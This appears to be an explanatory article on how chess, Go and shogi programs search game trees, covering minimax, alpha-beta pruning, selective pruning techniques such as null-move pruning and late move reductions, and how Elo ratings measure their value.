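# Search depth, pruning and knowledge in chess, Go and shogi programs

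## Game trees, plies and playing strength

Programs that play chess, Go and shogi choose their moves by looking ahead. From the current position, a program generates legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers, and so on. It skips most of these continuations, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move with the best outcome it can count on. Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess played on a 9-by-9 board, where players may return captured pieces to play as their own. In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory.

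Chess, Go and shogi each have two players who move in turn, with no dice or hidden cards. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) puts them in a single formal class of finite games, in which the current position and the chosen move completely determine the next position. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon explained that every chess position is either a win that White can force, a win that Black can force, or a draw if both sides play correctly. Two players of unlimited intellect, he wrote, would look at the pieces and then resign or agree a draw without playing. Nobody has a practical method for telling which of the three results applies to a given position.

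### The game tree and minimax

Each position in a game tree is a node, and the current position is the root. Each legal move is a branch that leads to a new position. One move by one player is a *ply*, so a full chess move, White's and then Black's, is two plies. The *branching factor* is the average number of legal moves in a position.

A tree two plies deep is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The numbers below are the scores of the nine final positions, in pawns, from White's point of view.

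| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worst case for White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +2 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −3 | +5 | −3 |
| C | −1 | 0 | +3 | −1 |

White plays A, because a move is worth what White gets after Black's best reply. A is therefore worth +1, C is worth −1 and B is worth −3. B has the highest average over the three replies (+3.7), and one of them wins White the equivalent of a queen, but a competent Black picks the one that leaves White three pawns down.

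The rule is to take the minimum wherever Black moves and the maximum wherever White moves, working from the last ply back to the root. Plaat (1996), in *Research & Re-search*, a thesis on search algorithms, describes the same step as returning the value of the best move to the parent position, for alternating sides, and this gives *minimax* search its name. If f is the score of a final position, the two-ply value is

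value = max over White's moves of (min over Black's replies of f)

and a four-ply search computes max, min, max, min in the same way. The order matters because the players choose in that order, each knowing what the other has just done.

### Why no program searches to the end

If the tree extended to every checkmate and draw, minimax would play perfectly without estimating the value of any position. Such a tree is too large to search, because a tree with b moves at every node and a depth of d plies has b^d lines of play.

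Shannon took about 30 legal moves for a typical chess position, so that one move by each side gives roughly 10^3 possibilities, and 40 such moves give 10^120 variations. At one variation per microsecond, Shannon wrote, the first move would take more than 10^90 years. (That is a very safe lower bound: the arithmetic comes to about 10^106.)

Later estimates use different inputs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Go program AlphaGo, gives 35 legal moves per position and 80 plies per game for chess, and 250 moves and 150 plies for Go. For shogi, *Some properties of Shogi (Japanese chess) as a game* (Matsubara and Handa, 1994) reports an average of about 80 legal moves per position, rising above 100 in the endgame, and attributes the difference from chess to the reuse of captured pieces. A shogi game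 lasts around 115 plies. The last column of the table, taken from *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, counts positions, while the column before it counts lines of play.

| Game | Branching factor | Plies per game | Lines of play (b^d) | Possible positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 35 | 80 | about 10^123 | about 10^47 |
| Shogi | 80 | 115 | about 10^219 | about 10^71 |
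| Go | 250 | 150 | about 10^360 | about 10^171 |

These are rough numbers. The 35 for chess is a middlegame figure. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports a factor of about 20 near the start of the game, measured by how fast the number of positions grows from one ply to the next. The formula b^d also assumes that every node has the average number of branches. In *Average Branch Number and the Complexity of Game Trees*, Ohtsuki and Koizumi (2020) proved that the average and the depth do not determine the number of lines. A tree two plies deep with three branches at every node has nine lines. If the root instead has 100 branches and the 100 nodes below it share 203, the average is still three (303 branches from 101 nodes), but the tree has 203 lines. For a given average and depth, the size of the tree has a minimum but no maximum.

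The number of positions, which does not depend on b^d, leads to the same conclusion. It is much smaller than the number of lines because many different move orders reach the same position, which is called a transposition. A program could in principle store the right move for each position and never search, but *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* puts humanity's total storage capacity on the order of 10^20 bytes, and chess alone has some 10^47 positions.

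Complete solutions exist for the last phase of a chess game. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the Lomonosov tables, which hold perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, compared with 32 at the start of a game. The web-accessible version takes up 140 terabytes. In the longest win, the stronger side needs 545 moves to give mate.

### Stopping early and judging the position

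So a program has to stop somewhere short of the end and estimate who is better. The rule that does this is the *evaluation function*: it takes a position and returns a number without looking any further ahead. Shannon gave a sample for chess, in which each bracket is White's count minus Black's:

f = 200(kings) + 9(queens) + 5(rooks) + 3(bishops and knights) + 1(pawns) − 0.5(doubled, backward and isolated pawns) + 0.1(legal moves)

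If White has a rook against Black's bishop and pawn, one more doubled pawn than Black, and eight more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.8 = +1.3, a bit better than a pawn ahead. The king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon called the pawn-structure and mobility weights rough estimates and meant the formula only as an illustration, but chess programs kept its general form for decades. They usually express the result in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. According to Regan, a typical program starts from 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, around 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, then adjusts for things like king safety.

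How much search a program needs depends on how good its evaluation function is. Shannon's extreme example is Nim, in which players take matches from piles. Write the pile sizes in binary, one under the other. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can win. With this exact rule, a machine can play perfectly by looking one ply ahead. No such rule is known for chess, and Shannon doubted that one would ever be found. Go positions are even harder to evaluate, and Silver and colleagues recall that researchers had believed the task to be intractable.

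An approximate evaluation function gives badly wrong results if the program applies it in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White's queen has taken Black's, White appears to be a queen ahead, even though Black will recapture on the next ply. Shannon concluded that the function is meaningful only in quiet positions, with no exchange in progress.

### Looking further, skipping more, judging better

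When the time per move is fixed, a program's designers have to trade off how deeply it searches, which branches it skips, and how well it evaluates the positions where it stops. A more elaborate evaluation takes longer to compute, so the program searches fewer nodes and reaches less depth. Skipping branches lets it search deeper, but a skipped branch may contain the winning move.

Shannon's paper distinguishes two strategies for choosing which moves to search. A *type A* strategy examines every legal move to a fixed depth. Shannon thought it would be slow and weak. Searching three moves by each side means evaluating about 10^9 positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even at one microsecond per position, and the search would stop in the middle of exchanges. A *type B* strategy follows forcing lines until the position is quiet, and uses a preliminary test to decide which moves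 to search. Checks, captures and attacks would get high priority, and the test would become stricter deeper in the tree.

Shannon modelled type B on human play. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud over a position, considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all. Shannon also warned against a test that throws out moves which merely look bad at first sight. Leaving a piece where the opponent can take it is often a very strong move, because the capture loses to another move.

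Early programmers mostly followed Shannon in preferring type B. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular until the 1970s, when type A programs had enough processing power and efficient enough algorithms to overtake it. Today's programs are closer to type A, with selective features added.

The usual way to express how much a program skips is the *effective branching factor*, B. If a search to depth d visits N nodes, then

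N = B^d, so B = N^(1/d) and d = log N / log B.

Some programmers instead divide the number of nodes visited at one depth by the number visited at the depth before. The two methods agree closely for a tree that grows steadily. Regan gives rough figures for chess. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. Alpha-beta search, which skips only branches that provably cannot change the result, reduces B to about 6 at best, and searching the less promising moves less deeply reduces it to under 2. The table applies the formula to a search of one billion nodes.

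| Effective branching factor | Depth from 10^9 nodes | Extra depth from doubling the nodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 (no skipping) | 5.8 plies | 0.19 ply |
| 6 (exact skipping) | 11.6 plies | 0.39 ply |
| 2 (exact and risky skipping) | 29.9 plies | 1 ply |

Search depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes searched. With a branching factor of B = 6, searching four plies deeper requires 6^4, or about 1,300, times as many nodes. Lowering B therefore increases depth far more than any ordinary gain in hardware speed.

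Unlike the 5.8 in the top row, the 29.9 in the bottom row is a *nominal depth*, the limit that the program reports. A program that shortens most lines does not examine everything to that limit, and it follows some lines well beyond it. The reported depths of two programs with different skipping rules are therefore a poor guide to which one examines more.

### Measuring playing strength

What matters in the end is whether any of this wins games. The standard measure is the Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

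expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a loss 0 and a draw one half. A lead of 70 points gives an expected score of 0.60, 200 points gives 0.76 and 400 points gives 0.91, which is odds of ten to one. The official table of the international chess federation, in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), agrees at 70 and 200 points but has 0.92 at 400, a difference too small to matter here. Go players can use the same scale. Silver and colleagues equate a gap of 230 points, or a 79% chance of winning, with roughly one amateur dan, the unit of rank among strong amateurs.

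Experimenters mostly use the formula backwards. They play a match between two versions of a program, often copies that differ only in search depth (a *self-play match*), and convert the score s into a rating difference:

D = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))

A score of 64 points from 100 games gives a difference of 100 Elo. The uncertainty after 100 games is large, with a standard error of about 36 Elo if none of the games were drawn. Draws reduce the random error, but they also make a rating gap between very strong programs harder to interpret.

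An Elo rating is relative to a pool of opponents. The formula uses only the difference D between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player would change no prediction, and FIDE's regulations call the scale "an arbitrary one". Two ratings are comparable only if games connect the players, either directly or through common opponents. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system, and that forty years of notable human-machine matches under tournament conditions total a few hundred games at most. The difference between a program's rating on a computer list and a grandmaster's FIDE rating is therefore unreliable. In a self-play match, the pool contains only two versions of the same program. If the deeper-searching version is rated 200 points higher, it scores about 76% against the shallower one, but this does not measure how much the extra depth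 would gain against a human or an unrelated program.

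## Exact pruning: how alpha-beta search doubles the reachable depth

Alpha-beta search skips only branches that cannot change the result, so it gives the same answer as minimax to the same depth while scoring far fewer positions. Programmers have used it since the end of the 1950s, and several seem to have invented it independently. Plaat names John McCarthy and Arthur Samuel in the United States, and Brudno, who described an identical algorithm in Russian in 1963.

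### A cutoff, step by step

The nine-position tree from the previous section is big enough to show the method. The program examines White's moves, and Black's replies to each, in the order the table lists them.

- After A, the replies score +2, +1 and +4, so A is worth +1. White can now count on at least +1.
- After B, the first reply scores +9 and the second −3. Black can hold White to −3, so the program drops B without looking at the third reply.
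- After C, the first reply scores −1, which is already worse for White than +1. The program drops C and skips its other two replies.

The skipped reply to B cannot change White's choice. Call its score x. B is worth the minimum of +9, −3 and x, which is −3 or lower whatever x is. White can get +1 from A, so White will never play B. In the table x was +5, but +100 or −100 would have led to the same choice. In all, the program has scored six positions instead of nine.

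In deeper trees the same reasoning applies to both players, so the program carries two numbers down each line. *Alpha* is the best score White can already force by choosing a different move earlier in the line. *Beta* is the lowest score Black can already hold White to by doing the same. White will avoid a position worth alpha or less, and Black will avoid one worth beta or more.

```
search(position, depth, alpha, beta):
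    if depth = 0 or the game is over:
        return evaluate(position)
    if White is to move:
        best = −infinity
        for each legal move:
            best = max(best, search(new position, depth − 1, alpha, beta))
            if best ≥ beta: return best      (Black will avoid this position)
            alpha = max(alpha, best)
    else:
        best = +infinity
        for each legal move:
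            best = min(best, search(new position, depth − 1, alpha, beta))
            if best ≤ alpha: return best     (White will avoid this position)
            beta = min(beta, best)
    return best
```

The first call sets alpha to minus infinity and beta to plus infinity. Without the two lines that return early, this is plain minimax.

Plaat works through a larger example, four plies deep with two moves at every node. At one point Black has a move that holds White to 12. After Black's alternative, White has a continuation worth 80, so the program skips White's other continuation. Later, having found that one of White's first moves is worth 12, the program examines the other. Three plies below the root, it reaches a position where Black has a reply that scores 10. It skips Black's other reply because White can already get 12 by choosing differently at the root. Programmers call this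 a deep cutoff. In all, the program scores 11 of the 16 final positions and finds the correct value, 35.

The proof covers only the search. If the evaluation function misjudges a position, alpha-beta reproduces the mistake that minimax would have made.

### The best case

How much the method saves depends on luck, or on good guessing. In the best case, the program tries the best move first in every position. For a tree with b moves at every node and a depth of d plies, Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, proved that the number of final positions, or leaves, that it must then score is

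b^ceil(d/2) + b^floor(d/2) − 1

where ceil rounds up to a whole number and floor rounds down. (According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Michael Levin had pointed out the same formula in 1961.)

Plaat explains the two powers as two proofs. Proving that White can get at least a certain score requires only one good move for White in each position, but every possible reply by Black. Proving that White can get no more than that requires every move for White, but only one good reply to each. Each proof branches only on every other ply, which halves the exponent. The two proofs share one leaf, the end of the line in which both sides play their best moves, so the formula subtracts one to avoid counting it twice.

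For chess, with b = 35 and d = 6, minimax scores 35^6 leaves, or about 1.84 billion. In the best case, alpha-beta scores 35^3 + 35^3 − 1 = 85,749 leaves.

| Depth in plies | Leaves for minimax | Leaves for alpha-beta, best case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 5 | 52,521,875 | 44,099 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 10 | about 2.8 × 10^15 | 105,043,749 |
| 12 | about 3.4 × 10^18 | 3,676,531,249 |

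Plaat considers a machine that evaluates a million positions per second, which was relatively fast in 1996. With two hours for 40 moves, it can evaluate 180 million positions per move. In that time, minimax would finish a 5-ply search but get only a small part of the way through a 6-ply one. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta would finish 10 plies.

Averaged over odd and even plies, the best-case tree grows by a factor of about 5.9, the square root of 35, with each extra ply. This is the effective branching factor of about 6 from the previous section, and *Sequential Computer Chess* (1995) gives the same figure.

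### Trying good moves first

These savings disappear when the moves are badly ordered. If the program searches the moves of the small example in the order B, C, A, it scores all nine positions, because each move is better for White than the one before and nothing can be cut off. If it searches A first, and looks at Black's −3 reply to B before the other replies, it scores five, which is the Knuth-Moore minimum for b = 3 and d = 2.

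The program cannot know the best move in advance, but to discard a bad move it only has to find a reply good enough to refute it, and often several replies will do. Captures are a natural first guess. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, quotes an early programmer's advice to try all captures first, starting with the most valuable piece captured, because a capture often refutes a bad move. The program can make better guesses by using results from its earlier searches.

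Most programs use *iterative deepening*, searching to a depth of one ply, then starting again and searching to two, then three, and so on until time runs out. If each ply multiplies the work by six, all the shallower searches together take only about a fifth as much work as the last one, and the best moves they find are good candidates to try first at the next depth. Marsland measured an average overhead of just 5% compared with going straight to the final depth, even without a table to carry moves over from one search to the next. With such a table, the repeated search often took less time than the direct one. A program that runs out of time also has a move ready from its last complete search.

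The *transposition table* stores positions that the program has already searched. To look up a position quickly, the program needs a short key for it. It usually assigns a random number to each combination of piece type and square (12 × 64 in chess, plus a few for special rules) and combines the numbers for all the pieces on the board with the exclusive-or operation. When a piece moves to an empty square, the program updates the key with two more exclusive-or operations, one to remove the piece from its old square and one to add it to the new one.

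Each entry in the transposition table holds a score, a note of whether that score is exact or only a bound, the best move found, and the depth of the search behind it. If the program reaches a stored position by a new order of moves, it may find an exact score from a 6-ply search. If it now needs only five plies from there, it uses the stored score without searching. If it needs seven, the score is too shallow to use, but the program can try the stored move first, and if that move causes a cutoff, it doesn't have to generate the others. A stored bound may also raise alpha or lower beta.

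In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured how much a transposition table saves by recognising repeated positions. In chess at nine plies, it made the best-case tree about four times smaller. At six-fold growth per ply, that is worth roughly three quarters of a ply. This is in addition to the Knuth-Moore saving, because the Knuth-Moore formula assumes that no two lines of play reach the same position. The table saved less in Othello, where one move can change many squares and playing the same moves in a different order often gives a different position.

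For the many positions that are not in the table, programs use *killer moves*, typically the two moves that have most often caused cutoffs at the same ply. If White is threatening mate, for example, the mating move refutes almost every Black move that ignores the threat. Once the program has found the mating move after one such Black move, it tries that move first after all the others. The *history heuristic* extends the idea to the whole tree by counting how often each move, identified by its start and end squares, has proved best or caused a cutoff. The program tries moves with high counts early.

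These aids overlap, so their combined benefit is less than the sum of their separate benefits. Schaeffer (1989), in *The History Heuristic and Alpha-Beta Search Enhancements in Practice*, therefore tested every combination of the enhancements then in use. The history heuristic and transposition tables together accounted for 99% of the possible reduction in tree size for trees up to eight plies deep.

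### Testing moves instead of scoring them

Once the program has a good first move, it only has to check that none of the others is better, which takes less computation than finding their exact scores. If the first move is worth 5 and all scores are whole numbers, the program can search the next move with alpha = 5 and beta = 6. No score lies between the two, so the search only determines whether the move is worth at most 5 or at least 6. Programmers call this a *null-window search*.

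Marsland illustrates the saving from a null-window search with a tree of eight leaves, in which White moves, Black replies and White moves again. The first of White's two initial moves is worth 5. After the other move and Black's first reply to it, White has a continuation worth 9. Ordinary alpha-beta also scores White's other continuation, because it might be worth more than 9, and the exact value would matter if Black had no better reply. A null-window search skips that continuation, because the 9 is enough to show that this reply doesn't hold White to 5, and goes on to Black's other reply. That reply holds White to 3, so White's second option is no better than the first, and the search has proved this by scoring one leaf fewer than alpha-beta.

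*Principal variation search* applies this throughout the tree. (The principal variation is the line of best play that the search predicts.) The program searches the first move in a position normally and tests each of the others with a null window. If a test shows that a move is better, the program has to search it again to find its score. These repeats would cancel out the work saved if the moves were poorly ordered, but with good ordering they are rare, and the transposition table shortens them. Plaat reports that in practice the tests save more work than the repeats add. Most high-performance programs of the 1990s used a close variant called NegaScout.

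### How close programs come, and what remains

By the 1990s, better move ordering could add little depth. Plaat and colleagues tested tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello on 20 positions each. At nodes with a deep search below them, if any move caused a cutoff, the first one tried did so more than 90 to 95% of the time. Near the leaves, where most of the nodes are and where the transposition table gives no help, the rate fell to about 90% for the chess program. They also collected earlier measurements of the size of chess programs' trees relative to the best case: 2.2 times for Belle, 1.5 for Hitech, 1.4 for Phoenix and 1.2 for Zugzwang. If the tree grows six-fold per ply, perfect ordering would have let Belle search less than half a ply deeper, and Zugzwang about a tenth of a ply.

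Some of these figures overstate how efficient the programs are. Going from an even depth to an odd one mostly adds positions where the program has to search every move, so the order of moves makes no difference. Going from odd to even mostly adds positions where one good reply is enough, so the program does extra work whenever it tries a wrong move first. Plaat and colleagues found that programs were clearly less efficient at even depths, and they recommend judging programs at those depths.

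They also showed that the search tree can be smaller than the usual best case. When two replies refute a move, one may need a much smaller tree to prove it, for instance because it starts a series of checks that leave few legal answers. Nobody knows how to find the set of refutations with the smallest tree without searching nearly everything. A program can partly remedy this by looking up all the positions one move ahead in the transposition table, in case one of them already gives a cutoff. In Phoenix this cut the number of leaves by 22% at nine plies, equivalent to about a seventh of a ply.

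Even with perfect ordering, the tree still grows exponentially, by a factor of 35 for every two extra plies. Doubling the depth again, from 12 plies to 24, would mean examining about 6.8 × 10^18 leaves, which would take more than 200 years at a billion per second. Most of the work goes into refuting bad moves. Even when a line gives away the queen for nothing, the program must search it to full depth, because exact pruning lets it skip alternatives to the refutation but not the refutation itself.

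To search much deeper, a program has to cut some of these refutations short without proof that doing so is safe. Marsland noted in 1986 that selective pruning might shrink the tree below the Knuth-Moore minimum, but he found the existing methods unreliable and advised against them. Later chess programs took the risk, using techniques such as null-move pruning and late move reductions.

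## Selective pruning: searching unpromising moves less deeply

Chess programmers tried risky pruning long before the 1990s, mostly without success. According to *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2008), early type B programs, which searched only a few plausible moves in each position, kept missing tactics. Once programs that searched every move could search five plies deep, type B programs frequently lost to them. *Variable Depth Search* adds that discarding moves after a quick look is far harder for computers than it appears to be for people.

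The plausible-move programs judged moves by how they looked. The methods that succeeded later mostly rely on a shallower search, which can still be wrong but catches many of the tactics that the earlier programs missed.

### Null-move pruning

Suppose Black has just given away the queen for nothing, and the program has eight plies left to search. With exact pruning, it must find a White move that keeps the advantage through all eight. Null-move pruning first runs a shallower search in which White passes. The rules of chess forbid this, but it in effect gives Black two moves in a row. If White's score is still at or above beta, the program assumes that at least one of White's real moves would do as well. It then drops the position without trying any of them, because Black would have avoided it.

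After a real move, seven plies would remain. After the pass, the program searches 7 − R plies, where R is the depth reduction, typically 2 or 3. With 35 moves per position and perfect ordering, R = 2 makes the search about 35 times smaller. The program uses a null window because it only has to test whether the score reaches beta. If the score falls short, the program searches White's real moves as usual, and only the time spent on the smaller search is wasted. The program never passes when in check, because the opponent could then take the king, and it never lets both sides pass in a row, because that leads back to the same position.

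David-Tabibi and Netanyahu measured how much searching different values of R save and what the search then misses. They ran their research program, Genesis, on 138 tactical puzzles, searching to 10 plies. They also ran it on two sets of positions with a forced mate, searching 8 plies for the mates in four and 10 plies for the mates in five.

| Setting | Nodes for the 138 puzzles | Puzzles solved | Mates in four found (of 434) | Mates in five found (of 353) |
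| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R = 1 | 11.0 billion | 71 | 433 | 347 |
| R = 2 | 1.89 billion | 66 | 385 | 292 |
| R = 3 | 0.86 billion | 65 | 379 | 286 |
| R = 3, verified | 1.45 billion | 71 | 431 | 340 |

Going from R = 1 to R = 3 cut the number of nodes by a factor of 13, and the program solved six fewer puzzles. The losses on the mates look worse, but every setting searched to the same depth, while in a real game a program with R = 2 would use the saved time to search deeper. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu cite extensive experiments by Ernst Heinz, who found in 1999 that R = 2 did better overall than 1 or 3. Heinz also got good results by using R = 3 near the root and R = 2 near the leaves.

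The method fails in *zugzwang*, where passing would be better than any legal move. An example is a position with White's king on d6 and a white pawn on e6 against a lone black king on d8. With White to move, the game is a draw, because after the pawn advances with check and Black's king steps to e8, White must either give up the pawn or stalemate Black. Black loses if it is Black's turn, since the king has to step aside and let the pawn through to become a queen. If the program reaches this position with Black to move, and a draw would be enough for a cutoff, it lets Black pass, finds that White cannot win, and scores the lost position as safe.

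Zugzwang is rare in the middlegame but common when only kings and pawns are left, so programs turn off null-move pruning in those endings. How well null-move pruning works in other games depends on their rules. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, notes that passing is legal in Go, and that zugzwang matters more in Othello, where programs either don't use null moves or use them differently.

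The last row of the table shows David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's own remedy. When a pass scores high enough for a cutoff, the program reduces the remaining depth by one ply and searches the real moves instead of cutting off immediately, using ordinary null-move pruning further down. If no real move reaches beta although the pass did, the position is a zugzwang, and the program searches it again at the original depth. In a 100-game match at an hour per game, Genesis with verified R = 3 scored 68.5 points against Genesis with ordinary R = 2, a lead of about 135 Elo with a standard error of nearly 40.

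Other programs did not necessarily gain as much. In the computer-chess forum thread *verified null move*, the programmer Robert Hyatt (posting as bob) reported that in his own test the method was worth nothing at best and might lose a couple of Elo. The Genesis match also changed both the verification and the value of R, so its result doesn't show how much verification is worth by itself.

### Late move reductions

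Programs sort moves so that the best usually comes first. If the sorting is good, a move near the end of the list is probably bad, and late move reductions take advantage of this. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Late Move Reductions*, programs typically search the first three or four moves to full depth. If none of these causes a cutoff, they search many of the remaining moves less deeply. If one of these moves scores above alpha, the program normally searches it again at full depth.

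Suppose a position has 35 moves, none of them good enough for a cutoff, and each takes about the same amount of work to refute. Suppose also that each extra ply of depth multiplies the work by six. If the program searches four moves to full depth and the other 31 two plies less deeply, the total work drops from 35 full searches to the equivalent of about 4.9. The saving compounds because the program applies the same rule in the positions below. Programmers had used versions of this idea for years, but it spread widely in 2005, after Fruit and Glaurung, two programs with public source code, adopted it.

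The second search corrects the score when the shallow search overrates a bad move, but not when it underrates a good one, because the score then stays below alpha and the program doesn't search the move again.

Reductions typically delay the discovery of quiet sacrifices. Suppose White can leave a rook to be taken and play a king move that forces mate on the ninth ply, counting the king move as the first. The king move captures nothing and gives no check, so it comes late in the move list. A full 9-ply search would find the mate. If the program reduces the king move by three plies, it sees only a lost rook, and it can't find the mate until the nominal depth reaches 12. If White's follow-up moves are also quiet, the program may reduce those too and take even longer to find the mate. Shannon had warned against discarding this kind of move on first sight. A program that only reduces the move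 still finds the mate eventually, because each round of iterative deepening adds depth to every line.

Stockfish, an open-source chess program maintained by volunteers and the strongest today, throws away more than 90% of the moves. Its developers explain in the FAQ that plain minimax would therefore find some short mates at a lower depth, a drawback they accept.

### Futility pruning

Near the leaves, a program may skip some moves entirely instead of searching them less deeply. Suppose White is a rook down with one ply left to search, so the evaluation is −5, and White already has a line worth 0 elsewhere (alpha = 0). A quiet move wins no material and rarely improves the evaluation by more than a pawn or two. With a margin of 2, the program assumes that a quiet move can raise the evaluation to at most −5 + 2 = −3, which is still below alpha. It therefore skips every quiet move and searches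 only captures and checks.

The same test also works in reverse. If White's evaluation is far enough above beta and little depth remains, the program assumes that Black cannot close the gap in the remaining plies, and returns immediately. Both versions require only an evaluation and a comparison, and they save so much work because most nodes in a tree are near the leaves.

This pruning goes wrong when a quiet move gains more than the margin. With three plies left, a knight might move to a square where it attacks the king and queen together, then capture the queen two plies later. The evaluation just before the knight's move doesn't account for this. Programs therefore use a larger margin when more plies remain, and usually exempt moves that give check, which would keep this knight move from being pruned.

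### The horizon effect

Even without pruning, a program that stops at a fixed depth can misjudge a position. Suppose Black's bishop is trapped, and White's king needs two moves to reach it and a third to take it. Black is to move, and the program searches six plies. After most of Black's moves, White takes the bishop on the sixth ply, so the program scores those moves at −3 for Black.

But Black can also push a pawn to attack White's queen, and White takes the pawn. These two plies delay the bishop's capture to the eighth ply, outside the search. The program scores the pawn push at −1 and plays it. On its next turn it faces the same problem, and may give up another pawn. Black eventually loses the pawns and the bishop. The chess programmer Hans Berliner named this the *horizon effect*. Null-move pruning and late move reductions make it worse by bringing the horizon closer in the lines they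 shorten. Most of the mates that Genesis missed at R = 2 and R = 3 were beyond the reduced horizon.

*Quiescence search* keeps a program from stopping to evaluate a position in the middle of an exchange. When the program reaches its depth limit, it continues to search captures, and in some programs checks, until the position is quiet. Capturing is optional, so the side to move can always accept the evaluation of the current position instead. In the earlier example, where White's queen had just taken Black's, the program now also searches Black's recapture and no longer counts White as a queen ahead. Accepting the current evaluation relies on the same assumption as the null move, that having the turn is never a disadvantage, so it also fails in zugzwang.

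Quiescence search doesn't save the bishop, because after six plies White's king stands next to it but it is Black's turn, and the search lets Black accept the current evaluation. To see threats like this, the program has to search particular lines more deeply, which it does with *extensions*. The simplest adds a ply after a check. The side in check usually has only a few legal replies, so the extra ply takes little computation. Many programs have also added a ply for recaptures.

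*Singular extensions* are more general. If one move is clearly better than all the alternatives, the line depends on that move, and the program searches it a ply deeper. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Singular Extensions*, the motivation is that plain minimax spends too little effort on critical lines. Testing every move would take a lot of computation, so Stockfish uses a restricted version, introduced in 2009. It takes the best move stored in the transposition table and searches all the others to about half the depth. If none comes close to the stored score, it extends the stored move. Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival program Rybka, thought this was apparently the main reason for Stockfish's large jump in strength that year.

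*Optimizing Selective Search in Chess* (2010) treats pruning and extensions as two parts of one method, in which the program uses the time saved by pruning to search more promising parts of the tree. No theory determines how much to prune or extend. *Learning to Play* warns that even quiescence search takes a lot of experimentation to get working, because it interacts with the evaluation function.

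### What each rule is worth in Elo

The Stockfish project has measured the value of its rules by switching them off one at a time and playing thousands of games against the complete program. The developer VandeVondele (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*, ran 60,000 games for each feature. Singular extensions turned out to be worth about 60 Elo. Razoring, an older rule that abandons positions with very low evaluations after only a quiescence search, was worth 2. bmc4 (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20211221-1247*, repeated the exercise with 20,000 games per feature, at ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and put the statistical error at 1.8 Elo. The updated comments in the program's code give these values:

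| Rule switched off | Elo lost |
| --- | --- |
| Late move reductions | 98 |
| Skipping single moves at shallow depth (including futility pruning) | 98 |
| Singular extensions | 58 |
| Futility pruning of whole positions | 25 |
| Null-move pruning | 22 |
| Check extensions | 1 |

A loss of 98 Elo means scoring about 36% against the complete program. The figure for null-move pruning is surprisingly small for a technique that changed computer chess in the 1990s, probably because Stockfish without null moves still has futility pruning and late move reductions, which cut down many of the same positions. In a program with no other selective rules, null moves would presumably be worth much more.

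For the same reason, adding up the Elo values makes no sense. VandeVondele (2020), in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231*, measured futility pruning again and found that its value had risen from about 30 Elo to about 50. Only the rule's margins had changed, and VandeVondele attributed the increase to changes elsewhere in the search. He also found that the gain from futility pruning depended strongly on the time per game, unlike the gain from singular extensions.

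By the end of 2021, the value of futility pruning had fallen to 25 Elo, and the value of skipping single moves had fallen from about 200 to 98. Stockfish had switched to a neural evaluation function in the meantime. Stronger programs also draw more games, which shrinks every Elo difference, so the rules may not have become less useful.

### Deep Blue's broad search

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with hardly any of this pruning. It ran on a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the match. In three minutes, it searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies, and it used extensions, including singular extensions, to follow forcing lines much further.

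At that speed, the program searches about 23 billion positions in three minutes, which gives an effective branching factor of 7. This is slightly worse than the 6 of alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering, as expected for a program that spends many of its nodes on extensions and quiescence search.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu call Deep Blue "probably the last brute-force searcher". Other leading programs had already adopted risky pruning by then. Such programs won every World Computer Chess Championship from 1992 until the pair's paper first appeared in 2002, running on far slower machines than Deep Blue.

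On one core of a 2019 desktop processor, a recent version of Stockfish searches about 1.3 million positions per second, roughly a hundredth of Deep Blue's speed. On the fastest machines, Stockfish exceeds 500 million positions per second, four times Deep Blue's average. Its developers describe version 18, from January 2026, as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. Selective search accounts for only part of the improvement over Deep Blue, because Stockfish also judges positions much better.

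### Node counts and nominal depth

The Stockfish project's *Useful data* page lists how many nodes each version needs to reach a given nominal depth from the starting position. The last column gives the effective branching factor, B = N^(1/d), where N is the number of nodes and the depth d is 49.

| Version | Nodes at depth 20 | Nodes at depth 40 | Nodes at depth 49 | B at depth 49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
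| 10 | 4.19 million | 10.0 billion | 120.6 billion | 1.68 |
| 15 | 1.49 million | 181 million | 3.42 billion | 1.57 |
| 17 | 0.63 million | 41.4 million | 357 million | 1.49 |
| 18 | 0.78 million | 59.8 million | 433 million | 1.50 |

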